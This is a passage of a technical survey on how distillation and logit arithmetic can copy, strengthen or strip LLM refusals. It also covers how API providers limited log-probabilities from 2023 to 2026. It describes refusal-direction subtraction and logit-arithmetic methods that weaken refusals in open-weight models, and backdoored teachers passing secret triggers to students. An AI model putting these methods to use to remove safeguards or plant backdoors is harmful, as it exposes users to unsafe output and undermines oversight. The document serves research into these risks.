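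Copying refusals as text can therefore work, depending on the wording of the refusals and on the student. Training on simple refusals also lowered scores on school mathematics problems, from 70% to 61% for Llama and from 92% to 88% for Qwen.

*To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous conference submission from 2025, found that distillation from logits reduced safety about 50% more than distillation from text. Zhang and colleagues, who cite this result, had expected a student model to learn its teacher's caution better from probabilities than from text.

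### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also pick up a teacher's habits from data unrelated to those habits. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A developer instructs a teacher to love cats and has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. The developer discards anything that isn't a number, then trains a student on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before training.

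The effect is mostly reliable when the teacher and student started as the same model. One explanation, proposed by Zur and colleagues, is that raising the probability of one token unavoidably raises the probabilities of others. In the four-token toy model, the logit for "Sure" is always the sum of the logits for "Sorry" and "Well", so training that raises the logit for "Well" and leaves the one for "Sorry" unchanged must also raise the one for "Sure", unless it changes the output layer. A student with the same output layer has the same link between tokens, but a student with a different one could learn to say "Well" more often without becoming more likely to say "Sure".

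Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Most experiments with open-weight models train students with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size is set by its rank. In one test, the probability that a Qwen student's reply mentioned wolves was 8.9% before training. It rose to 50.4% after training at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512, and across the experiments the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. When the researchers tested the rank-32 student without the prompt used in training, the probability fell to 12.9%. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

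A willingness to answer harmful requests might pass between models in the same way as a harmless preference for wolves. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened each model's refusals by subtracting some of the refusal direction from its internal vectors as it generated text. They then had the weakened model answer harmless prompts from a set of 1,000, and trained an unaltered copy of the same model on the answers. Each student model was therefore aligned at the start, and its training data was only text, with no harmful requests.

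The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model answered:

| Amount subtracted | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the student's change divided by the teacher's. In the last row, the Qwen student rose from 6% to 60% while its teacher rose from 4% to 92%, so the ratio is 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama-2, the ratio stayed near zero until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, then reached 0.25 and 0.32. The 0.32 is less trustworthy because the Llama-2 teacher produced garbled text in 19% of its replies at the highest setting.

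The students lost refusals here because their teachers had lost them, not because they trained on harmless data. When the teacher was intact, students trained on its harmless answers complied with only one or two more requests in a hundred. Training a model on its own ordinary answers changes it little, whereas the Dolly answers that damaged Gemma came from another source.

The signal may not have been well hidden. The researchers removed garbled answers but did not change the wording of the rest, so a teacher with weakened refusals might have sounded noticeably more eager to please. They also trained with LoRA at rank 16 and did not check whether the effect persists when all the weights are trained.

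Someone copying a commercial model would rarely have a student that started as the same model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a teacher's attitude to harm passes to students from other families. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people and one less so, and had both answer ordinary science questions, keeping only those that every version answered correctly. They then trained three aligned students with different base models on the answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

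After training, the students faced scenarios in which a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a risk to people. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The cautious teacher made all three students more careful than they were before training. A second pair of teachers, made from a Mistral model, had weaker and less consistent effects.

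The students' answers to openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. This doesn't rule out refusals passing between model families in this way, because the two Qwen teachers answered 5.5% and 5.0% of the HarmBench requests, which left almost no difference for the students to inherit.

Tang and Yen also ran a version in which the students never saw the teacher's text. Each student wrote its own answers to 6,943 questions, and the teacher supplied only log-probabilities for those answers. The gap between students of the two teachers was smaller, 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite, but still larger than chance would explain. Log-probabilities alone can evidently pass on a disposition. An API that returns log-probabilities only for its own model's output would not directly supply the scores used here.

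In the text version, much of the signal came from a few tokens. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "rather". Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap. Some caution passed through science questions, so a copier may not need to sample refusals to pick it up. But these results concern choices in difficult scenarios, and nobody has shown that a model's refusals pass to an unrelated student this way.

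### Distilling safety on purpose

Distillation can also strengthen refusals if a developer designs it to. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) make a teacher from an aligned model by adding the refusal direction to its internal vectors. The teacher then refuses almost everything. When asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, one of these teachers replied that cleaning showerheads was neither recommended nor safe.

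The researchers next find the tokens that matter for refusing. They have the teacher refuse harmless requests, compare its log-probabilities with the original model's at each position, and note which tokens' log-probabilities have risen the most. The 50 tokens that come up most often form the safety set, which includes openings such as "Sorry" and words that give reasons, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

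The student starts as the original model and generates its own replies to 100 harmful prompts. At each position, training moves the student's probabilities for the 50 safety tokens towards the teacher's and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. It does this by reducing the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the teacher and student in the usual formula and penalises the student most for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

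The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests answered across seven tests, and the percentage of 805 harmless requests refused:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9, then 0.9 | 2.2, then 4.0 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6, then 1.5 | 1.4, then 2.7 | 96.5 |
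| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3, then 4.1 | 2.1, then 2.2 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8, then 3.5 | 1.6, then 1.2 | 100 |

The Qwen models improved the most, and the Llama models only slightly. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed. The two Qwen students refused nearly twice as many harmless requests as before, though the rates remained low. The researchers counted the students' refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that also counts some replies that do answer.

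The students learned almost none of the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests. Their training included only harmful prompts, so it contained no examples of that habit. This also supports the sampling explanation, since a student that copies a teacher on one kind of prompt need not copy it on another. Limiting the training to 50 tokens probably contributed too.

The method can also fail badly. When Li and colleagues chose the safety tokens using replies from the original Llama-3-8B instead of the altered teacher, they ended up with mostly paragraph breaks. The student learned to insert blank lines, and the share of JailbreakBench requests it answered rose from 1% to 75%.

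*SafeSteer* requires a model that can already refuse and access to the teacher's internal vectors, which no API provides. It therefore doesn't show that distillation can give refusals to a model without any. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) comes closer to a real transfer. Its teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had safety built into its original training, while its student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the student had written, it came close to the teacher's resistance to attacks and kept most of its own usefulness. Using text the teacher had written worked less well, and could leave the student less safe than ordinary safety training would have.

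A likely reason is that a teacher that scores the student's own text can correct the student's mistakes. If the student begins a reply to a dangerous request with "Sure", the teacher's scores can train it to switch to a refusal. A safe teacher's own replies would rarely begin that way, so they would contain few examples of how to recover. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses the same approach to train written safety rules into a model's weights. The teacher has the rules in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without having the rules in its own.

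A developer who copies safety this way has to trust the teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) distilled initially clean students from teachers that refused harmful requests unless a secret trigger appeared. With a poisoning rate of 3%, the trigger then worked on the students up to 70% of the time. In most settings, students picked up the hidden behavior sooner from the teacher's top-K probabilities than from single sampled tokens.

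### Filters outside the model

Many providers don't rely on the model alone to refuse. Jahan and Sun note that medical systems may combine the model's own training with separate classifiers and filters that check its replies, and that customers see only the final text. A copy trained on that text lacks these classifiers and filters, so it could refuse less often than the original service even if it imitated the model perfectly.

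None of these experiments measures how much filters contribute to refusals. Most of the teachers were open-weight models that the researchers could run without a provider's filters, so missing filters can't account for the losses in their students. Missing filters also can't explain why the students in the o1-mini experiment did worse after training than before. To isolate the filters' effect, researchers would have to compare a commercial model's answers with and without its filters, then compare both with a copy's answers. Only the provider could easily make the first comparison.

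Filters could also make copying from log-probabilities riskier than copying from text. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% after a dangerous request, and a filter replaces its reply with a standard refusal. A student model trained on the text would learn to refuse, but if the API still returned the original model's log-probabilities, a student trained on those would learn to comply. A provider can prevent this by withholding log-probabilities whenever a filter replaces a reply.

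Whether copies lose safeguards "by default" depends on which model the copier starts from. A base model has no refusals to lose and will probably gain few from training on harmless prompts. An aligned student usually keeps many of its own refusals. Even after the chat-template training that did the most damage, the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen students still refused most harmful requests in five of the six results. The teacher's refusals are a poor guide to how many the student will keep, because most of the student's refusals came from its own safety training, and ordinary fine-tuning could have weakened them just as much.

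## Moving or cancelling safety training with probability arithmetic

Distillation transfers refusals by changing a student model's weights. Researchers have also given refusals to a model without training it, by running it alongside one or more other models, combining their probabilities at each step, and picking the next token from the result. This works well on open-weight models, but it requires much more information than a commercial API normally returns.

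### Reading alignment training as a reward

The arithmetic relies on a particular way of reading the difference between an aligned model and its base model. Many developers align models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They build a reward function that scores replies roughly as human raters would, then train the model to write replies that score well. A model that pursued the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to fool the reward function, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

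E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

The prompt is x, y is a complete reply, and r(x, y) is its reward. The model in training is π, and π(y|x) is the probability it assigns to reply y. π_ref is the reference model, from before this training. E is the average over replies sampled from π, and D is the KL divergence. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible model has a simple formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took from earlier work:

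π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the original objective turns it into

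β · log Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model in training. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other model can do better than π*.

Z(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how replies compare. Apart from the Z(x) term, the reward is β times the gap between the trained model's log-probability for the reply and the reference model's. Someone with both models can therefore work out which replies training made more likely, and by how much, without seeing the reward function.

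Suppose a small base model complies with a dangerous request 80% of the time and refuses 20%, while its aligned version complies 10% of the time and refuses 90%. The change in log-probability is log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 for complying and log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 for refusing. With β set to 1, the implied reward is 3.58 higher for refusing than for complying. Training multiplied the odds of a refusal by 36, from 0.25 to 9.

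Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this difference the "behavior delta". They point out that it exists for any fine-tuned model, however its developer trained it, because one can always define a reward for which that model is optimal. The difference doesn't reveal what the developer intended, and it includes everything that changed between the two models, such as tone and formatting as well as refusals. The reference model in reinforcement learning has usually already learned from example answers, so subtracting the original base model captures the effects of both that earlier training and the reinforcement learning.

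The reward in this derivation belongs to a complete reply, but a model picks one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the difference means for a single token:

β · [log π*(token) − log π_ref(token)] = r + V(after) − V(before)

Here r is any reward for the token itself. V, the value of an unfinished text, is the total future reward, minus the penalty, expected when the trained model completes it. "Sorry" gets no reward itself, but its log-probability rises because a reply that begins with "Sorry" will probably become a refusal, which raters prefer. The difference at each token therefore depends on how the trained model would continue. Another model might continue differently after "Sorry", which is one reason to test whether the difference still works after moving it to that model.

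### Adding the difference to a larger model

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, moved the difference from a small pair of models to a larger base model. At every token, their method, called proxy-tuning, calculates

log p(combined) = log p(large base) + log p(small aligned) − log p(small base) + constant

The constant makes the combined probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the large base model complies with the dangerous request 90% of the time. Adding and subtracting logarithms is the same as multiplying and dividing probabilities, so the calculation for the small pair in the earlier example is:

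| | Comply | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Small aligned model | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Small base model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Large base × small aligned ÷ small base | 0.1125 | 0.45 |
| Combined model, after rescaling | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The combined model refuses 80% of the time, less often than the small aligned model. Proxy-tuning transfers the effect of training, which multiplied the small model's odds of refusal by 36, but the large base model started from lower odds.

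Mitchell and colleagues had published the same formula a few months earlier as a way to study what each stage of training contributes. In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small aligned model favors place names but doesn't single out the right city. The large base model has learned the city but tends to give other facts, such as the year. Combining the two models produces the right city. Mitchell and colleagues note that the formula is exact only for complete replies, which would require summing the probabilities of every possible reply. Rescaling at each token is a workable approximation.

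Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Meta's Llama 2 models. They took the difference between the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models and added it to the base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their safety test, ToxiGen, shows a model a list of hateful statements about a group of people and checks whether it adds another. The table also gives the percentage of answers to misleading questions that were both true and informative, and the percentage of school mathematics problems solved:

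| Model | Toxic continuations | True and informative | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 0.0 | 81.3 | 23.0 |
| 13B base | 70.4 | 49.1 | 6.6 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 0.1 | 82.0 | 26.4 |
| 13B chat | 0.0 | 80.4 | 32.4 |
| 70B base | 67.4 | 53.9 | 9.6 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 0.0 | 85.1 | 32.0 |
| 70B chat | 0.0 | 79.6 | 51.8 |

Proxy-tuning removed almost all the toxic continuations, and the larger models still answered more questions correctly than the 7B chat model. However, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved far fewer mathematics problems than the chat version that Meta had trained directly. In answers to misleading questions, proxy-tuning most increased the probability of words typical of a cautious assistant, in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide".

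The toxicity test was easy because almost any chat training would stop a base model from simply continuing the list. The models also came from one family, so the difference between the two small models was more likely to work on the larger one.

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested proxy-tuning on harder benchmarks. On its own, the base model Qwen2.5-7B avoided giving a harmful answer to 47.3% of HarmBench requests. Proxy-tuning raised this to 88.6% when the aligned model also had 7 billion parameters, but only to 62.3% when it had half a billion. The second result is more relevant to moving safety training from a small model to a large one, since anyone who has an aligned model of the same size can run that instead. On WildJailbreak, a collection of longer and more deceptive prompts, the small aligned model raised the rate only from 20.1% to 22.0%.

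*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one of many later variations, which blends models each tuned for a different goal, such as safety or programming, and can change the balance without retraining. The best blend cut toxic continuations to nearly zero and improved scores in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Related arithmetic has also weakened refusals in open-weight models, and Shi and colleagues list jailbreaking among the uses their framework covers.

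### Borrowing refusals across vocabularies

Proxy-tuning adds up values for the same token in different models, so all the models need the same vocabulary. This rules out many combinations of models from different developers. In June 2026, Chawla and colleagues introduced AlignBeam, which translates between vocabularies. They designed it for specialised models, such as medical and financial ones, that had lost their refusal behaviour through further training.

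AlignBeam pairs the specialised model with a small aligned one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each of the first few positions in a reply, it takes the aligned model's 50 most probable tokens and converts them to text. It then looks for a single token in the specialised model's vocabulary that matches each piece of text. For models from different families, about 12% of the tokens have no such match, and the standard version drops them. For the rest, AlignBeam averages the two models' probabilities and rescales the results.

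It does this for three alternative openings, usually six tokens long. The specialised model then completes each opening by itself, and another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct picks the safest reply.

AlignBeam transfers the aligned model's own preferences rather than the change that training made, because it doesn't subtract a base model. In the earlier example, averaging the large base model with the small aligned model would give 50% for complying and 50% for refusing, whereas proxy-tuning gave 20% and 80%. The advantage of AlignBeam is that the user doesn't need the aligned model's base version.

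The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused, before and after Chawla and colleagues added AlignBeam:

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 17.5, then 94.4 | 15.0, then 79.6 | 13.3, then 19.7 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2, then 91.7 | 16.8, then 78.4 | 14.1, then 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6, then 94.8 | 23.4, then 79.6 | 42.7, then 33.2 |
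| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2, then 80.6 | 12.6, then 63.5 | 11.5, then 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (shared vocabulary) | 91.9, then 95.8 | 61.7, then 80.8 | 16.1, then 20.9 |
| Average | 38.1, then 91.5 | 25.9, then 76.4 | 19.5, then 21.0 |

Chawla and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". When they used a separate model to judge whether each reply was harmful, the average share of safe replies rose from 66.5% to 97.2% on AdvBench and from 54.2% to 89.2% on HarmBench. The gains are smaller by this measure because the judge model also classified gibberish as safe, and the unaided base models produced a lot of it. On WildJailbreak, the financial model's refusals fell by 9.5 percentage points by the phrase count, but its share of replies judged safe fell only from 43.2% to 41.4%. Most of the drop in refusals was therefore probably a change in wording.

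Most of the effect came from the first few tokens. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with more weight on the aligned model, mixing just three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench to 92.7%. Most models continue refusing once a reply has opened with a refusal. DeepSeek-Math sometimes apologised and then gave the harmful answer, so the researchers had to mix 20 tokens for that model. Moving token preferences between models has this weakness because an opening such as "Sorry" helps only if the recipient model goes on to refuse. AlignBeam also has little influence on attacks that draw out harmful content later in the reply, which is probably why results on WildJailbreak hardly changed.

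Some of the improvement didn't come from the aligned model's safety training. When Chawla and colleagues replaced that model with its base version, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 69.4% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 17.5% without AlignBeam and 94.4% with the aligned model. They attribute the remaining effect to how AlignBeam generates several replies and chooses between them. The base version may also have contributed refusals, since another Qwen base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, refused 91.9% of the AdvBench requests unaided. Some models released as base models have evidently already learned to refuse, and subtracting one would understate the effect of safety training.

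A much cruder defence, which starts every reply with a fixed refusal and lets the model continue from there, did about as well as AlignBeam. With it, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests and 82.0% of HarmBench requests. The model also refused slightly more harmless requests than it did with AlignBeam.

AlignBeam made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 26.0% of the harmless requests in one collection, up from 10.0%, and 22.3% in another, up from 11.0%. Across the four models with timing results, generating a reply took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long. A faster version that follows only one opening roughly doubled the time and kept about 80% of the benefit.

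Scores for mathematics and medical knowledge each fell by 0.4 percentage points. The mathematics result, a drop from 77.0% to 76.6%, is reassuring. The medical model scored only 13.1% to begin with, so its result is weak evidence about whether AlignBeam preserves skills.

None of this changes the recipient's weights. The refusals last only while the aligned model runs alongside it, so the system's operator can switch them off. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes blending logits as giving finer control over a model in exchange for extra computation.

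### What a commercial API would have to provide

An outsider might want to use a commercial model as the source of safety training, moving its refusals to another model, or as the model whose behaviour they change. These two uses require different access.

To use a commercial model as the source for proxy-tuning, an outsider needs log-probabilities from both the aligned model and its base model. Providers rarely offer the base model. OpenAI's ada and babbage, which it has since shut down, were partial exceptions. Substituting another base model would mix the effect of safety training with every other difference between the two models.

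AlignBeam-style blending would require less, because it doesn't use a matching base model and needs only a few tokens from the source. But Chawla and colleagues used the aligned model's top 50 tokens, more than commercial interfaces return, and tested only open-weight models. A simpler way to find out whether a commercial model would refuse a request is to send the request and read the reply, which doesn't require log-probabilities.

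To change a commercial model, an outsider can use open-weight models as the small pair. These can often share the commercial model's vocabulary, because companies such as OpenAI publish the software that splits text into tokens. The outsider would also need the commercial model's log-probabilities for every token that the arithmetic might promote. Adding refusals would have little purpose, because a commercial chat model already refuses harmful requests. Weakening its refusals would face the same limits on access to log-probabilities.

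In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) took a developer's point of view. They trained a small model to reweight a larger one's probabilities for a particular task, and urged companies to release logits because closed models didn't provide them. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) seems to contradict that last point, reporting that 8 of 14 major services returned token logits. But that count includes services that host open-weight models, and it doesn't establish that any service offered a matching base model or the full vocabulary.

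### How much of a refusal a top-20 list shows

A list of the 20 most likely tokens omits the probabilities of all the others, which proxy-tuning often needs. When Liu and colleagues used a small model trained on worked mathematics solutions, the combined models put four hash symbols before the final answer in over 99.7% of cases, as the training solutions did. The base models would hardly ever have done this unprompted. An outsider who could only reorder those 20 tokens couldn't promote a token that wasn't among them.

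In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (May 2026), Park, Park and colleagues measured how often refusal-related tokens appear in such a list. They compiled phrases typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "harmful", which came to 51 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tried three kinds of jailbreak on the model, with 60 harmful prompts for each, and checked which of the 51 tokens a top-20 interface would have shown at each step. On average, it would have shown 2.0% to 3.2% of them, or one to two tokens. Even a top-200 list would have shown only 6.5% to 10.9%.

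These percentages count refusal tokens without weighting them by probability. If "Sorry" has a probability of 90% and none of the other 50 refusal tokens makes the top 20, the list includes only 2% of the refusal tokens but nearly all of the probability of refusing. The average also covers the whole reply, and refusal words don't fit at most positions in an ordinary sentence. The measurement therefore doesn't show that a top-20 interface hides 97% of a model's tendency to refuse.

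A list of the top 20 tokens is a poor basis for calculations that use many refusal tokens at once. Park and colleagues track a score that subtracts the average logit of refusal tokens from that of compliance tokens. When they recalculated it from only the top 20 tokens, it had the same sign as the original score at just 52% to 58% of steps, little better than chance. They concluded that their method needs full logits or direct access to the logits of the refusal and compliance tokens.

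### A new query for every token

The arithmetic often picks a token that the commercial model would not have chosen. The outsider then has to send back the reply so far, including that token, and ask for the next set of log-probabilities. This works only if the API lets callers supply the beginning of a reply for the model to continue. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 500, it takes 500 queries, and the model reads about 175,000 tokens of input in total instead of 100.

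This last requirement limited Liu and colleagues when they tried proxy-tuning on a commercial model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI's API returned the top five log-probabilities but always started a new reply, so they could only change one-token answers. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news, with options A to D. The small pair was Llama 2 7B and a version they had trained further on news articles retrieved for those questions.

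Proxy-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on about 3,500 current-events questions from 54.2% to 56.5%, an improvement too large to attribute to chance. The experiment did not involve refusals, and the method would not have worked for a normal reply.

A caller could try to avoid the repeated queries by setting logit biases once, which the API then applies to every token of the reply. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) started from the same kind of reward with a KL penalty and showed that the ideal correction depends on the prompt and on the text so far. A fixed set of biases matches it exactly only if the correction favours the same tokens by the same amounts everywhere. Their guarantee weakens as the correction varies more and as replies get longer.

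The ideal correction for refusals clearly depends on the request. "Sorry" should become more likely after a request for a bomb recipe but not a bread recipe, whereas a fixed bias makes it more likely after both. Cohen and colleagues used fixed biases to improve open-weight models' results in mathematics and reasoning, but didn't test safety.

Researchers with full access to open-weight models have used smaller aligned models, including ones from other families, to make base models refuse harmful requests. None of these experiments used log-probabilities from a commercial model's API to move its safety training to another model or weaken its refusals. The only experiment on a commercial service changed single-letter answers to questions about the news.

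## How providers restricted log-probabilities from 2023 to 2026

An attack on a commercial model depends on what the API returns, and providers have changed this repeatedly. In early 2024, OpenAI and Google made it harder to combine logit bias with log-probabilities after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack on the output layer. Providers did not explain most later restrictions. By September 2026, neither OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nor Google's Gemini 3 models returned log-probabilities, although some smaller models and many open-weight ones still did.

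### OpenAI's changes in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 OpenAI ran two interfaces for generating text. The older one, Completions, returned log-probabilities for the tokens a model generated and, with the echo option, for the tokens in the prompt. Chat Completions, the newer interface for models such as GPT-4, returned none at first, but OpenAI said that year that it was working to add them.

Log-probabilities for prompt tokens let a developer measure the probability a model assigns to text it didn't generate. A developer could compare two candidate answers, for example, by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each. The option also let attackers use fewer queries. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a single query could return the top log-probabilities at every position in a long prompt.

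In 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting requests that combined echo with log-probabilities, though it still allowed either one alone. Customers reported that the limit took effect for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in October and didn't apply to base models. One customer wrote in *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints* that they relied on the feature for a core use, were already considering open-source models, and would move to them sooner if they lost it.

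By 20 December 2023, OpenAI offered log-probabilities through Chat Completions, but only for generated tokens and for at most the top five candidates at each position. Callers could still use logit bias to bring other tokens into the top five, as both teams that studied the output layer did.

On 3 March 2024 OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. In the three-token example from the start, a caller who adds 5 to the logit of "Well" will still usually get "Well" as the reply. But the top two log-probabilities are now "Sorry" at −0.41 and "Sure" at −1.41, the same as without the bias, so the caller can no longer use them to work out how far "Well" is below "Sorry".

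The change also disrupted ordinary uses. A developer in *Logit_bias does not work now* had been giving a few tokens a bias of 100 so that the top log-probabilities would cover only those tokens, which is a convenient way to compare a fixed set of answers. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a customer used logit bias to make a model answer "B", and it did, but the returned log-probabilities were still higher for openings such as "The" and "Option".

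At about the same time, OpenAI raised the maximum K from 5 to 20, according to a user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. Customers could then see more tokens per position, but could no longer choose which ones.

### Reasoning models and GPT-6

OpenAI's reasoning models, which generate hidden intermediate steps before they answer, began with o1-preview in September 2024. A user in the discussion *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* noted that no reasoning model since then had offered log-probabilities. Another developer there had used them to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, but had to remove the check after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

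OpenAI restored log-probabilities in some later GPT-5 models. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, introduced a setting that turns reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. Requesting them with any other reasoning setting produces an error, as does requesting them from the original GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano.

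Customers' reports seem to contradict this. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer who had turned reasoning off kept getting server errors from GPT-5.2 and asked whether OpenAI had withdrawn log-probability support. Another user then tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the chosen token's log-probability. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other three models failed on any request for two or more. In a further test, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives and GPT-5.4 mini returned a server error.

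These failures look more like faults than a change of policy. OpenAI's API normally returns an explicit message when log-probabilities aren't allowed, but the developers got a generic server error. Hsiao also collected log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which is consistent with the official rule.

With GPT-6, OpenAI's most capable model lost the feature again. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 announced GPT-6 Astra without log-probabilities and without the option of turning reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever reasoning is on. This implies that the GPT-6 models that can run without reasoning still return them:

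| Model | Release date | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 7 August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | With reasoning off |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | With reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | With reasoning off (implied) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | With reasoning off (implied) |

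A general API reference page can list options that a particular model doesn't support. OpenAI's *Create a model response* still listed log-probabilities as an option in September 2026, the month GPT-6 Astra was released without them. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support varies between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. A request can also succeed without returning log-probabilities. After customers reported this in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, an official-sounding reply said the field was optional by design and could be empty even when requested.

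### Google, Anthropic, xAI and hosts of open-weight models

Google restricted the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities shortly before OpenAI did in 2024, but continued to offer log-probabilities by themselves. Zhang, Rando and colleagues collected 20 log-probabilities at a time from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and Google published a guide to the feature in 2025.

In early 2026, developers reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had suddenly stopped returning log-probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI developers. Requests that had previously worked now failed with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model." One developer said Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too.

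In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt had tried both Vertex AI and Google AI Studio and asked whether the loss was a bug or a deliberate decision. A reply on Google's forum in August gave a clearer answer, describing the loss as "WAI" ("working as intended") and adding that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, so the earlier loss on Gemini 2.5 may have been temporary or limited to some versions.

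Anthropic had less to withdraw because it had never offered logit bias, according to Carlini and colleagues, and its public API isn't known to have returned log-probabilities.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) give the broadest count of which services return log-probabilities. They surveyed OpenRouter in December 2025, counting each model at each provider as a separate endpoint. Of the 710 endpoints they could reach, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities for the K most likely tokens, with K between 5 and 20. These included every available model from xAI, the developer of Grok, and several from OpenAI, including the GPT-4.1 series. Many of the others were open-weight models from families such as Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral.

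The survey counted endpoints, so a popular open-weight model could appear many times, and the 23% doesn't measure how many customers had access. It also doesn't measure how many services were vulnerable to recovery of the output layer, which requires logit bias as well as log-probabilities. The survey predates the restrictions on Gemini 3 and the release of GPT-6, so it can't show what xAI or any other provider offered in late 2026.

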